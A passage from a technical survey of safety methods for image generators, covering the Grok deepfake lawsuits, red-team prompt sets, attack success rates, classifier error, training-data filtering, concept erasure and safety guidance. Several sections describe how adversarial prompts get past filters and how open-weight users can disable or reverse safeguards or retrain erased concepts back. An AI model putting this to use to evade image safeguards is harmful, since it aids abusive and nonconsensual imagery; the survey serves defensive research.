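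On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns both X and xAI, over Grok's images. Stanciuc (2026) calls these the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over the images in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*. In *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, Virginia's attorney general alleges that Grok could turn a single photograph into a realistic nude or sexual image, while the company falsely promoted its safety.

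Both states rely on consumer protection law. According to Popular AI, Virginia accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards and hiding risks. Oregon makes similar claims and also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice. If the court accepts that argument, a provider could be liable in Oregon even if it made no false promises. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon up to $25,000. X's safety team replied that X and Grok prohibit such images, that users deliberately circumvented the safeguards, and that the company has since strengthened them.

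A safety test of an image-editing tool has to vary the photograph as well as the instruction, because a test that used only text prompts could miss serious harm. "Change her clothes to a bikini" is an ordinary instruction for a picture of an invented adult, but it can cause serious harm when the photograph shows a child or a real woman who has not agreed. The test also has to compare the pictures before and after editing, because under the EU ban an edit counts as manipulation only if it increases the exposure of intimate parts or changes the sexual activity shown.

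For adults, testers can use photographs of volunteers who consent to the edits, or synthetic faces. Synthetic faces protect people's privacy but are a weaker test, since a safeguard might treat them differently from real or famous ones.

### Prompt sets

Most published safety research tests models with text prompts. The best-known set is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023). It contains 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. The researchers collected them from a public search site, using keywords for hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. These categories draw on OpenAI's content policy, which means that much of the academic evidence measures compliance with rules close to a single provider's.

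Many I2P prompts do not openly ask for anything prohibited. They may combine a harmless description with an artist's name or a style that the model associates with nudity or gore. I2P therefore mainly tests whether a model produces harmful content that the user did not clearly request. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their classifiers flagged 39% of the images.

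Other sets test whether a determined user can get past the safeguards. MMA-Diffusion (2024) searches for prompts that contain no obviously sexual words but have embeddings close to those of an explicit prompt. A filter for banned words will miss these prompts, although the image network receives nearly the same information as it would from the explicit prompt. UnlearnDiffAtk (2023) searches for prompts that work on the specific model being tested, which takes more computation but can find weaknesses that a fixed list would miss. A model that does well on I2P can still fail these tests, because preventing accidental nudity is easier than blocking a user who keeps trying to produce it.

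None of these sets covers all safety standards. They contain no photographs to edit, and they cannot show whether a real person consented or whether a political image will mislead people. Fixed sets also become less informative once developers have seen them, since a developer can block the listed prompts without making the model safer on new ones.

### Attack success rate

Researchers usually summarise such tests by the attack success rate, the share of prompts that produced a prohibited image. The rate depends on how many attempts each prompt gets. Suppose every image has a 5% chance of being prohibited. With one image per prompt, the attack success rate is 5%. If a prompt counts as successful when any of ten images is prohibited, the rate is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty images, it is about 64%. Rates from two papers are comparable only if the prompts, number of attempts and definition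 of a prohibited image are the same.

A single refusal is weak evidence that a safeguard works, because a user whose request fails can try again and may get a different result. Popular AI reports that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results from Grok shortly before the state sued.

If none of n independent tests produces a prohibited image, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean tests, it could still be 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure. Even low failure rates matter for large services. A rate of 0.1% across the 4.6 million images that Grok posted would have meant 4,600 prohibited images. The 3/n estimate also assumes that the test prompts resemble what users will type, which is hard to ensure when users adapt to the safeguards.

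### Classifiers and human review

Most research teams can't inspect thousands of test images, so they usually use automatic classifiers to decide which ones are prohibited. Two especially common classifiers are NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts and draws a box around each, and Q16, which uses CLIP to recognise a broader range of disturbing content. Schramowski and colleagues counted an image as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. This catches more harmful images than either classifier alone but also includes false alarms from both, and Q16 is known to flag some harmless pictures.

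False alarms matter most when prohibited images are rare. Let s be the share of prohibited images that the classifier flags, f the share of permitted images that it wrongly flags, and π the true rate. The measured rate is then

m = s·π + f·(1 − π)

Suppose 1% of a model's images are prohibited, and a classifier catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the permitted ones. It will flag 5.9% of all images, and only about one in six of those will be prohibited. A model that never made a prohibited image would still have 5% of its images flagged, so a safety method that appears to reduce nudity from 20% to 5% may have removed it entirely.

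If s and f are known, a researcher can correct a classifier's measured rate of unsafe images, m, with π = (m − f)/(s − f), where π is the true rate, s is the share of unsafe images the classifier flags, and f is the share of safe images it wrongly flags. But classifiers tested on ordinary photographs may make different errors on generated paintings, or on the distorted bodies that some safety methods produce. Researchers should therefore estimate s and f from hand-labelled samples of the same model's images, taken before and after the safety treatment.

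The Grok estimate shows why rare categories need human review. If an automatic tool had wrongly flagged 1% of the other images as sexualised pictures of children, it would have produced about 200 false alarms in the sample, about twice the number of such pictures that reviewers counted (101).

People can also recognise meanings that a detector misses, such as mockery of a religious group through a harmless-looking object. For *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), volunteers tried to write innocent-sounding prompts that led to harmful images. Automatic classifiers labelled as safe 14% of the images that people considered harmful. The prompts were designed to be deceptive, so this rate does not apply to ordinary use.

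Human review is slow and can distress reviewers, who also disagree about what counts as satire or gore. A practical compromise is for people to check every image they can lawfully view in the most serious categories, and random samples of flagged and unflagged images in the others. The unflagged samples are needed to estimate how many prohibited images the classifier missed, since checking flagged images reveals only false alarms.

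### Why the worst category cannot be tested in the usual way

To measure an attack success rate, a tester has to let some attacks succeed and inspect the resulting images. If those images depict child sexual abuse, making or possessing them can be a crime, even if the purpose is to improve a safeguard. In a *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), the British minister David Hanson wrote that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when testing for such material, and that developers therefore cannot identify when safeguards fail. He gave the same warning about extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

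Developers can test indirectly whether a system would produce abusive images of children. They can check whether a filter rejects such requests before the model generates anything, or whether the model can produce adult nudity at all. The filter test doesn't show what the model would do if a prompt got past the filter, which is a particular problem for open-weight models because users can remove the filter. The nudity test may show that a model lacks a related ability, but if the model can draw nude adults, the test doesn't show whether it would also produce abusive images of children.

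The Crime and Policing Act creates a way to test directly by letting the government make regulations that give authorised testers a legal defence. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images from the internet, as possible testers. The defence can also allow organisations to possess generators built for abuse images so that they can study them, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The act itself authorises no one, so an organisation cannot rely on the defence until the government has made the regulations and authorised that organisation.

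The EU ban also allows safety tests, but only where national law does. Its exception for child abuse material applies when someone has a "without right" defence in the country concerned, and the Council's text gives red-teaming (testing a system by trying to make it fail) as an example of legitimate use. The regulation does not itself create that defence, so a company with testers in several countries has to check each country's law before its testers generate anything.

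## Filtering training data and erasing concepts from the model

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can check every prompt and finished picture, but users of an open-weight model can switch such checks off. The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that censored sexual images, but *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) points out that users could easily disable it because the code and weights were public. Data filtering and concept erasure affect the weights, so every copy of the model carries the protection.

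Users can still train an open-weight model further, so the protection is only as good as the effort needed to undo it. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, call a model secure against a given attacker if

t₁ + t₂ · Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time it takes to adapt the model, t₂ the time to make and check one image, and Q the number of attempts the attacker needs for a chosen chance of success. The developer sets t_max, for example at 20 years. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. These attempts take about 25 minutes at five seconds each.

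Users of a closed model usually can't adapt it, so its developer has to make Q very large. If the weights are open, users can often adapt the model in less than an hour. Creţu and colleagues argue that a real defence would make adapting the model about as much work as training a new one.

### How developers filter training data

A filter runs a classifier over every training image, and sometimes its caption, and drops those that score above a threshold. A lower threshold removes more prohibited images but also more harmless ones. LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion captioned images, includes a score for how likely each image is to be sexual or otherwise unsuitable. According to Creţu and colleagues, the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 used this score to leave out the images with the highest scores. LAION's compilers used keywords and digital fingerprints of known material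 to remove child abuse images. Fingerprints can find only copies of images already catalogued.

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) notes that other studies found hateful content and misogynistic stereotypes in the dataset. LAION withdrew it and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on the original, including early versions of Stable Diffusion.

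There is little to examine for hosted products. OpenAI says it uses safety classifiers to keep harmful material out of the training data for ChatGPT Images 2.5, but does not report their error rates.

Filtering can have side effects. OpenAI found in 2022 that removing sexual and violent images from DALL-E 2's training data made the model generate images of women less often, probably because the filter discarded more pictures of women than of men. OpenAI compensated by giving the remaining images different weights in training.

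Users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 complained of lower image quality, but filtering the training data may not have been the only cause, because the model also had a new text encoder. The model still produced nudity. On the I2P prompts, Gandikota and colleagues counted 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Training on that scale takes about 150,000 GPU hours, so researchers are unlikely to repeat it several times to isolate the filter's effect.

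### A controlled test of filtering

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison on a smaller scale. They trained the same flow-matching transformer several times, changing only the training images. The classifier LlavaGuard had labelled 1.2% of their 7.9 million images unsafe, in categories ranging from nudity to weapons and disasters. They removed those images for one model and added duplicates of them for others. Each model then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

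| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

On the 1,000 harmless prompts, the classifier flagged about 1% of images as unsafe regardless of the training data, which is roughly its error rate. Filtering therefore helped only on prompts for unsafe content. The proportion of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. When the team mixed the same 96,000 unsafe images into one million training images instead of eight million, the unsafe share of the output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.

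The 16.6% that remained after filtering might have come from unsafe training images that LlavaGuard missed, so Friedrich and colleagues discarded every image that any of four classifiers flagged. The rate fell only to 13.6%. Most of the training images were synthetic, but training on filtered real images from the web raised the rate to 23.1%. They conclude that the model assembles unsafe scenes from individually safe parts. This is plausible, but the measured rate depends heavily on the classifier, with the four classifiers' estimates for the same filtered model ranging from 9.2% to 19.3%.

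The text encoder also affected the unsafe rate. With filtered data, the rate was 14.7% for a model that used CLIP and 9.6% for one that used SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to steer away from unsafe meanings.

Filtering worked best for nudity and sexual content. The rates of hate and self-harm in outputs showed no significant link to the share of unsafe training images, perhaps because these categories depend more on context than on any single thing in the picture. Developers seem to have focused on the categories where filtering works. Across 17 open-weight models released between 2022 and early 2026, the unsafe share of outputs rose by about six percentage points a year, but nudity stayed flat while self-harm increased.

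Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering did not reduce quality as measured by FID, CLIPScore or ImageReward. But these metrics are averages over ordinary captions and could easily miss damage to a few subjects related to the filtered material.

### Combining permitted concepts

A model can combine things it has learned separately, such as an astronaut and a horse. Removing only abuse images from the training data is therefore not enough, because a model that has seen both children and adult sexual content may combine them. Child safety organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow this advice.

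Creţu and colleagues tested whether filtering works. They first compared more than 20 ways to detect children in images and captions. The best method found 94% of the children. In a dataset with 50 million pictures of children, it would miss three million.

They then trained models with the Stable Diffusion 1 design on filtered and unfiltered data. Since they could not lawfully or ethically test for abuse images, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the results. With filtering, it took only a few more attempts to get such a picture, though the children looked at least six years older. Further training removed most of the remaining protection, and they showed it could do so even when the filter had missed nothing. They conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

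The stand-in is a weakness of the study, because some combinations may be easier for a model than others. The side effects, however, were observed directly in the filtered models, which had trouble drawing playgrounds and produced fewer young women when prompted for "woman" or "mother".

A broader filter would be safer, but few users would want a general-purpose generator that cannot draw people. An earlier team removed all people from a training set and then could not get the model trained on it to draw any.

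### ESD: training the model to avoid a concept

Concept erasure starts from a finished model, which makes it far cheaper than retraining. Gandikota and colleagues call their method Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. Suppose the developer wants to erase churches. The aim is a new model with

p_new(x) ∝ p_ref(x) / p_ref(c | x)^η

where c is the word "church", p_ref is the original model, and η sets the strength. An image becomes less likely the more easily one could guess "church" from it. The same use of Bayes' rule as in classifier-free guidance turns this aim into a target for the predicted noise:

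ε_target = ε_ref(x_t, t) − η · [ ε_ref(x_t, t, c) − ε_ref(x_t, t) ]

Guidance adds more of the difference in square brackets, while ESD subtracts it. One training step works as follows:

1. The model being edited partly denoises an image for the prompt "church", which gives x_t.
2. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in x_t twice, once with the prompt and once without.
3. The program combines the two predictions into ε_target.
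4. It adjusts the edited model to reduce L = ‖ ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_target ‖².

If the original model predicts 0.10 at some position without the prompt and 0.30 with it, the target is −0.10 for η = 1 and −0.50 for η = 3. After 1,000 training steps toward such targets, the word "church" pushes the image away from churches. The method needs no training images, only the name of the concept.

One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the image network. It works well for erasing artists' styles, which usually appear because the user has named the artist. ESD-u changes the other layers and works better for nudity, which often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it. On the I2P prompts, ESD-u reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, compared with 417 for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

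Stronger erasure did more damage to ordinary objects:

| Strength η | Reduction in nudity | Drop in recognisable ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Gandikota and colleagues also erased ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object fell from 78% to 13%, but the share for the other nine objects also fell, from 78% to 63%. Erasing French horns reduced recognition of the other objects the most. Erasing churches removed the crosses, but the classifier still recognised a church in 54% of the images.

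### UCE: solving for the new weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced training with a calculation. In cross-attention, matrices W turn each text embedding into the numbers that the image network uses. Their method, UCE, looks for a new W that treats an erased concept as something harmless and leaves a list of other concepts alone:

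minimise Σ_erase ‖ W c_i − W_old c_i* ‖² + Σ_keep ‖ W c_j − W_old c_j ‖²

Here c_i is the embedding of an erased concept, such as an artist's name, c_i* is its replacement, such as "art", and c_j is a concept to keep. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, so it has an exact solution:

W = ( Σ_erase W_old c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_keep W_old c_j c_jᵀ ) · ( Σ_erase c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_keep c_j c_jᵀ )⁻¹

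A computer finds it in less than a minute.

The formula also shows why erasing a concept damages related ones. In the extreme case, an erased concept and a kept concept both have the embedding 1, which the old weight maps to 2. The target output is 0 for the erased concept and 2 for the kept one. The best compromise is W = 1, which outputs 1 for both, so the first concept is only half erased and the second is half lost. The less two embeddings overlap, the closer the edit can get to both targets.

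On the same ten objects as before, UCE left the erased object recognisable in only 2.6% of images without degrading the other objects. It also erased 100 artists at once with little change in general quality. Erasing 500 artists severely degraded the model, raising FID from 14.5 to 72.4 and reducing CLIP similarity to ordinary captions by a third.

### MACE: erasing a hundred concepts

In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) sought to erase many concepts without this interference. They noticed that a text encoder spreads a word's meaning into the embeddings of neighbouring words. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy.

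MACE therefore begins with a least-squares edit like UCE's, but applies it to the surrounding words, so that the model processes them as if the prompt had named something generic. Next, it trains a small add-on (LoRA) for each concept, which weakens attention to the concept's name in the part of the image where the concept would appear. This training focuses on later denoising steps because early steps determine only that there will be a face, and changing them to erase Bill Clinton could also degrade images of Bill Murray. Finally, another least-squares calculation merges the add-ons into one set of weights.

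Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked 100 others that they wanted to keep. A face recogniser identified the erased celebrities in 4% of images, down from 96%. The rate for the others fell from 94% to 85%. Both the merging and the focus on later steps mattered. When a plain weighted sum of the add-ons replaced the merging and the focus on later steps was removed, only 32% of the other celebrities remained recognisable.

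The same team compared several methods on nudity, using NudeNet as the detector. NudeNet's total includes feet, armpits and bellies, which make up half of the detections for the original model. The third column leaves these out, along with male chests.

| Model | All detections | Buttocks, genitals and female breasts | CLIP similarity to ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 743 | 320 | 31.3 |
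| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (filtered data) | 586 | 205 | 31.5 |
| UCE | 182 | 51 | 30.9 |
| ESD-u | 123 | 34 | 30.2 |
| MACE | 111 | 27 | 29.4 |

All three erasure methods removed far more nudity than data filtering did, although Stable Diffusion 2.1 used a looser filter than version 2.0. The last column shows that the more nudity a method removed, the less well its images matched ordinary captions.

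### AdvUnlearn and STEREO: training against attacks

Those counts come from a fixed list of prompts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested erased models with prompts that a program had altered to bring the concept back. Their own method, AdvUnlearn, builds such attacks into training. A program searches for the altered prompt c' that best revives the concept in the current model, the model then learns to resist it, and the two steps repeat. The model minimises

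L = L_ESD(c') + γ · E[ ‖ ε_θ(x_t, t, c̃) − ε_ref(x_t, t, c̃) ‖² ]

where L_ESD is the ESD loss and c̃ is a harmless prompt such as "a photo of a dog". The second term penalises changes to ordinary images, and γ sets its weight.

The table gives results for nudity. The attack success rate is 100% for the original model because the test uses only prompts that work on it.

| Method | Part changed | Attack success rate | FID |
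|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | none | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | image network | 73% | 18.2 |
| ESD with attacks, no second term | image network | 43% | 26.5 |
| ESD | text encoder | 4% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | image network | 65% | 19.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21% | 19.3 |

Editing the text encoder blocks many more attacks, but it ruins the images without the second term. AdvUnlearn's advantage was even larger for Van Gogh's style, where attacks succeeded 2% of the time against AdvUnlearn, 36% against ESD and 96% against UCE.

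AdvUnlearn's resistance comes with more computation and lower accuracy. Training took about 22 hours on one GPU, while UCE takes less than a minute. FID rose only modestly, but Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that the TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 63.1.

STEREO, from 2025, first searches for a varied set of attacks, then changes the image network to erase the concept once against all of them. Its developers reported that it resisted attacks better than earlier methods. The damage to ordinary images is harder to judge because, according to Yousaf and colleagues, the published tests of image quality used unsafe prompts from I2P.

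### Whether an erased concept is gone

Researchers have recovered supposedly erased concepts from models treated with ESD, UCE and AdvUnlearn by changing only the input. This suggests that much of the knowledge is still in the weights, since a short prompt can hardly convey what a church looks like. It is not quite proof because, as Zhang and colleagues note, some attacks optimise the input so freely that it can describe things absent from the model's training data. A better test would run the same attack on a model trained without any examples of the concept. If the attack succeeded much sooner on the erased model, that model must have kept some knowledge of the concept.

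Further training can also weaken protection, even when that isn't the intent. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe. The unsafe rate of the fully filtered model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, and the gap between it and the most contaminated model shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9. They suspect that the models became better at drawing in general, including at drawing unsafe things. This experiment used filtered models, and an erased model might lose its protection more easily because its weights are usually close to weights that could draw the concept well.

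Developers often have to erase concepts one after another, because they rarely know the full list at the start and new requests arrive after release. Each new edit starts from weights that earlier edits have already distorted, and it can partly undo those edits. Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD damaged the model more when they erased artists in sequence. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) removed up to ten styles from newer models. UCE's combined score for removing targets and keeping everything else dropped sharply when they made the edits one at a time.

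A developer can avoid the build-up by going back to the original weights and erasing every concept on the list together, if the list is not too long. For open-weight models, this helps only people who download the new version.

### What has been shown on current models

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but many newer models are transformers with a different structure. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 have no separate cross-attention layers, and they use a T5 text encoder as well as CLIP's. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) therefore describes ESD and UCE as not directly applicable to them.

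*Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) includes versions of ESD, UCE and MACE adapted for FLUX, but *GEM* (2026) left STEREO out of a comparison because that method did not work on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.

Kumar and colleagues provide some of the most detailed results for current models. Their method, BLOCK, replaces a layer that carries text information into the image network. The new layer gives nearly the same outputs but splits the information into many separate features, only a few of which are active for any word. To erase a concept, the developer redirects its features so that they act like an empty prompt. Preparing the layer takes between 10 and 100 minutes, and each erasure then takes about a second. For nudity on FLUX.1-dev, with the I2P prompts, they report:

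| Method | Detections | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 605 | 21.3 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.7 |
| EraseAnything (designed for FLUX) | 199 | 21.8 |
| BLOCK | 153 | 22.8 |

On FLUX, UCE removed about the same share of detections as on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It had left FID almost unchanged on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it clearly harmed the images on FLUX. The two newer methods did much less damage.

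Resistance to attacks is still weak. In four tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5, attacks succeeded 58% to 67% of the time on the original model, 41% to 55% after UCE and 25% to 37% after BLOCK.

Kumar and colleagues describe BLOCK as persistent even when users have full access to the weights, because there is no separate safety module to detach. This is an advantage over methods that edit only the text encoder, such as AdvUnlearn. Zhang and colleagues showed that AdvUnlearn's encoder can be plugged into related models, but this also makes it easy for users to replace. BLOCK's advantage is smaller for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, since anyone can still download the original models. It would matter more for a new model if the developer applied BLOCK before the first release, although users could still train that model further.

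## Training and guiding the model towards safe images

Developers can steer the model towards safe images instead of erasing a concept from it. For example, a prompt for a bloody street fight can produce a harmless scene in the same street. Developers can intervene while the model generates each image, or train it to produce safe images without intervention.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any retraining. Classifier-free guidance already predicts the noise with and without the prompt c. Their method, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), adds a third prediction for a text S that lists unwanted content, such as "violence", "nudity" and "blood". The sampler then uses

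ε̄ = ε_θ(x_t) + s · [ ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t) − γ ]

γ = μ · [ ε_θ(x_t, S) − ε_θ(x_t) ]

Here s is the guidance scale, equal to 1 + w in the earlier formula for guidance. The factor μ sets the strength of the correction separately for each number in the latent. Write D for ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, S). Then

μ = min( 1, s_S · |D| ) if D < λ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose that at one position the network predicts 0.10 without a prompt, 0.30 with the user's prompt and 0.40 with the unsafe text. With λ = 0.01 and s_S = 1,000, D is −0.10, so μ is 1 and γ is 0.30. At a guidance scale of 7.5, SLD changes the guided prediction from 1.60 to −0.65. If the user's prompt had given 0.50, D would be 0.10, so μ would be 0 and SLD would change nothing. Because s_S is so large, μ is nearly always 0 or 1.

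SLD can wait a few steps before it intervenes, which lets the layout form first. It can also build up momentum where the correction keeps pointing the same way. Schramowski and colleagues proposed four settings and tested them on their I2P prompts:

| Setting | Steps before SLD starts | λ | Images flagged as inappropriate | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SLD | – | – | 39% | 14.4 |
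| Weak | 15 | 0 | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.3 |
| Maximum | 0 | 1 | 9% | 18.8 |

The classifiers had an estimated false-alarm rate of roughly 9%, so the maximum setting may have left very little harmful content. When an image would have shown nudity, the medium setting tended to add a bikini, and the stronger settings tended to add something more like a dress.

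In a user study, participants judged that the SLD image matched the prompt at least as well as the original about 60% of the time, and that its quality was at least as high about 63% of the time. These figures count ties in SLD's favour, so they do not support Schramowski and colleagues' conclusion that people slightly preferred SLD.

SLD also reduced harmful content that users had not requested. For the prompt "japanese body", Stable Diffusion produced nudity in over 75% of images, compared with an average of 35% across equivalent prompts for 50 countries. SLD's strong setting cut these rates to 12% and about 9%, respectively.

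SLD works only if the model has learned what the unwanted content looks like, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all such images from the training data. Still, combining SLD with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, gave better results than either alone. Users of an open-weight model can leave out the correction or reverse its sign to get more harmful images.

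### Conflicts between kinds of harm

SLD's text S normally lists every kind of unwanted content at once. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a longer list gives better protection. They used 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts and varied only the content that SLD steered away from. The table shows the percentage of images that were harmful.

| SLD steers away from | Sexual prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Violent prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Sexual prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 |
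|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 | 50.2 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 | 40.4 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 | 7.8 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 | 18.2 |

Steering Stable Diffusion 1.5 away from hate raised the rate of sexual images by 5.2 percentage points. Xiang and colleagues conclude that suppressing one harm can amplify another. The evidence is fairly weak. With 500 prompts, chance alone could produce a gap of more than 5 points between two independent sets of images. The rate did not rise on Stable Diffusion 3, and with a more detailed list of keywords it rose by only 0.2 points.

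The evidence that long lists weaken protection is much stronger. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of harmful images was 3.2% when steering away from sexual content alone and 48.8% when steering away from all seven categories. The same pattern appeared on Stable Diffusion 3 and with other keyword lists.

For example, if the correction for sexual content is an arrow of length 1 and the correction for hate is an equally long arrow at 120 degrees to it, their average pushes away from sexual content with only a quarter of the original strength. In SLD the text encoder combines the keywords, so the effect is not a simple average, but Xiang and colleagues found that the directions for different harms often conflicted and that their relations changed during denoising.

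At each step, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG) computes g_h = ε_θ(x_t, h) − ε_θ(x_t) for every harm category h, which gives the direction in which that harm would push the image. It does the same for the user's prompt, then applies SLD only to the category whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to the prompt's.

CASG reduced harmful images from 25.2% with ordinary SLD to 9.8% across all the T2VSafetyBench prompts tested. On I2P, the rate fell only from 12.7% to 10.2%. FID and similarity to ordinary captions hardly changed. The main drawback is slower generation. With seven categories, an image took 10.3 seconds instead of 4.0.

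An alternative that takes less computation is to have a language model classify the prompt once, before generation. With GPT-4o as the classifier, the harmful rate on T2VSafetyBench was 12.3%, a little higher than CASG's. But on Unsafe Diffusion, a set of prompts written by people, it was 20.1%, worse than the 15.7% of ordinary SLD and about twice CASG's 9.8%.

### Learning how strongly to intervene

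SLD's settings stay the same for every image. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) instead trained a small policy network to set the strength of the correction as the image develops. The generator stays frozen. They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3.

Let Δ_c be the change that the user's prompt makes to the predicted noise, and Δ_u the change that an unsafe text makes. Where both have the same sign and Δ_u is not negligible, the method computes

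d = sign(Δ_u) · min( |Δ_c|, |Δ_u| )

and subtracts κ · a · d from the guided prediction. Elsewhere, d is 0. The policy chooses a between 0 and 1, and κ is a fixed maximum strength. In the earlier example, Δ_c is 0.20 and Δ_u is 0.30, so d is 0.20. The correction therefore scales with what the prompt itself contributes in the unsafe direction.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the policy acts every five steps. A second small network, the probe, estimates from the unfinished latent how unsafe the final image will be. The policy receives a reward when this estimate falls, minus penalties for strong corrections and for moving far from the original latent. At the end, it receives more reward if the image is attractive and matches the prompt, and loses reward if safety classifiers flag the image. The prompt-matching term uses the original prompt even if the user asked for nudity, so the outcome depends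 on how heavily the developer weights each term.

Han and Lee trained the policy on 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 ordinary captions. They compared it with SLD and with SAFREE, which removes unwanted meanings from the prompt's embeddings without training. The attacked prompts are prompts that several attack programs altered to get past safeguards.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5, plain prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5, attacked prompts | Stable Diffusion 3, plain prompts | Stable Diffusion 3, attacked prompts |
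|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 49% | 44% | 52% |
| SLD, maximum | 23% | 20% | 24% | 25% |
| SAFREE | 21% | 20% | 23% | 23% |
| Han and Lee | 21% | 17% | 23% | 19% |

The trained policy did no better than SAFREE on plain prompts and 3 to 4 percentage points better on attacked prompts. The classifiers used for these measurements also supplied the training reward, which may favour the method. The policy preserved image quality better than SAFREE. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID rose from 14.4 to 15.8, compared with 17.1 for SAFREE, while CLIP similarity fell from 0.33 to 0.30.

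The policy's largest advantage came when an attacker switched to an unsafe prompt halfway through generation and also altered the latent. This attack produced harmful images 33% of the time against the policy, compared with 58% against SLD and 68% against SAFREE. But the attack requires control of the sampler, and anyone with that control could remove the policy.

### Preference training with safe substitutes

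Early preference-training methods were designed with little attention to safety. Lamba and colleagues list no explicit safety aim for DPOK or for the reward-weighted method of Lee, Liu and colleagues. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted Diffusion-DPO for safety in *AlignGuard*, a method they first called SafetyDPO.

They needed pairs of images that differed mainly in whether they were safe, and created them without human labels:

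1. They started from 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, including hate, violence and sexual content.
2. A language model wrote unsafe prompts around each concept, then rewrote each prompt to remove the harmful part while changing little else.
3. The generator they wanted to align drew an image for each version.

This gave 23,690 pairs of prompts, of which they used 15,690 for training. The loss has two parts:

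L = L_DPO( x_safe preferred to x_unsafe, given c_unsafe ) + L_DPO( x_safe preferred to x_unsafe, given c_safe )

The first part teaches the model to draw the safe scene even when the prompt asks for the unsafe one. By itself, this would reward the model for ignoring prompts, so the second part trains it to follow the safe prompt. Leaving out the second part worsened image quality and, less predictably, raised the share of inappropriate images from 7% to 16%.

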